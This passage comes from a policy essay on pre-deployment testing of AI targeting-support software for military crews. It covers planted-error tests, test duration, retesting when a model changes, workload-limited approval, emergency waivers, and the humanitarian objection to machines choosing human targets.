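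These figures assume that the planted errors resemble real ones and that each tests the crew independently. Preparing good examples would take longer than running the test, and evaluators would need new ones for each region and type of target. But even with several rounds, testing could take weeks instead of years. A nine-day test would fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models.

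A pause of this kind requires less cooperation from rivals than a mutual halt does, because whatever its enemy does, a state benefits from knowing how its own crews perform. But if a supplier changed the model every week and each change required nine days of tests, the crew would never receive a current version. Evaluators could reserve the full test for changes to how the software finds or ranks targets, and use a shorter one for other changes.

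Approval would cover only the workload tested, so a commander who wanted to go from 720 targets a day to 2,000 would need new approval. In an emergency, a senior official might waive the pause for a defence against a new missile. But exempting any system that a commander called urgent would probably make the rule ineffective.

Tests cannot settle the objection to letting machines choose human targets. If a weapon passed every test and chose targets more accurately than soldiers do, a government that cared only about error rates might approve it, but the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would still want it banned.
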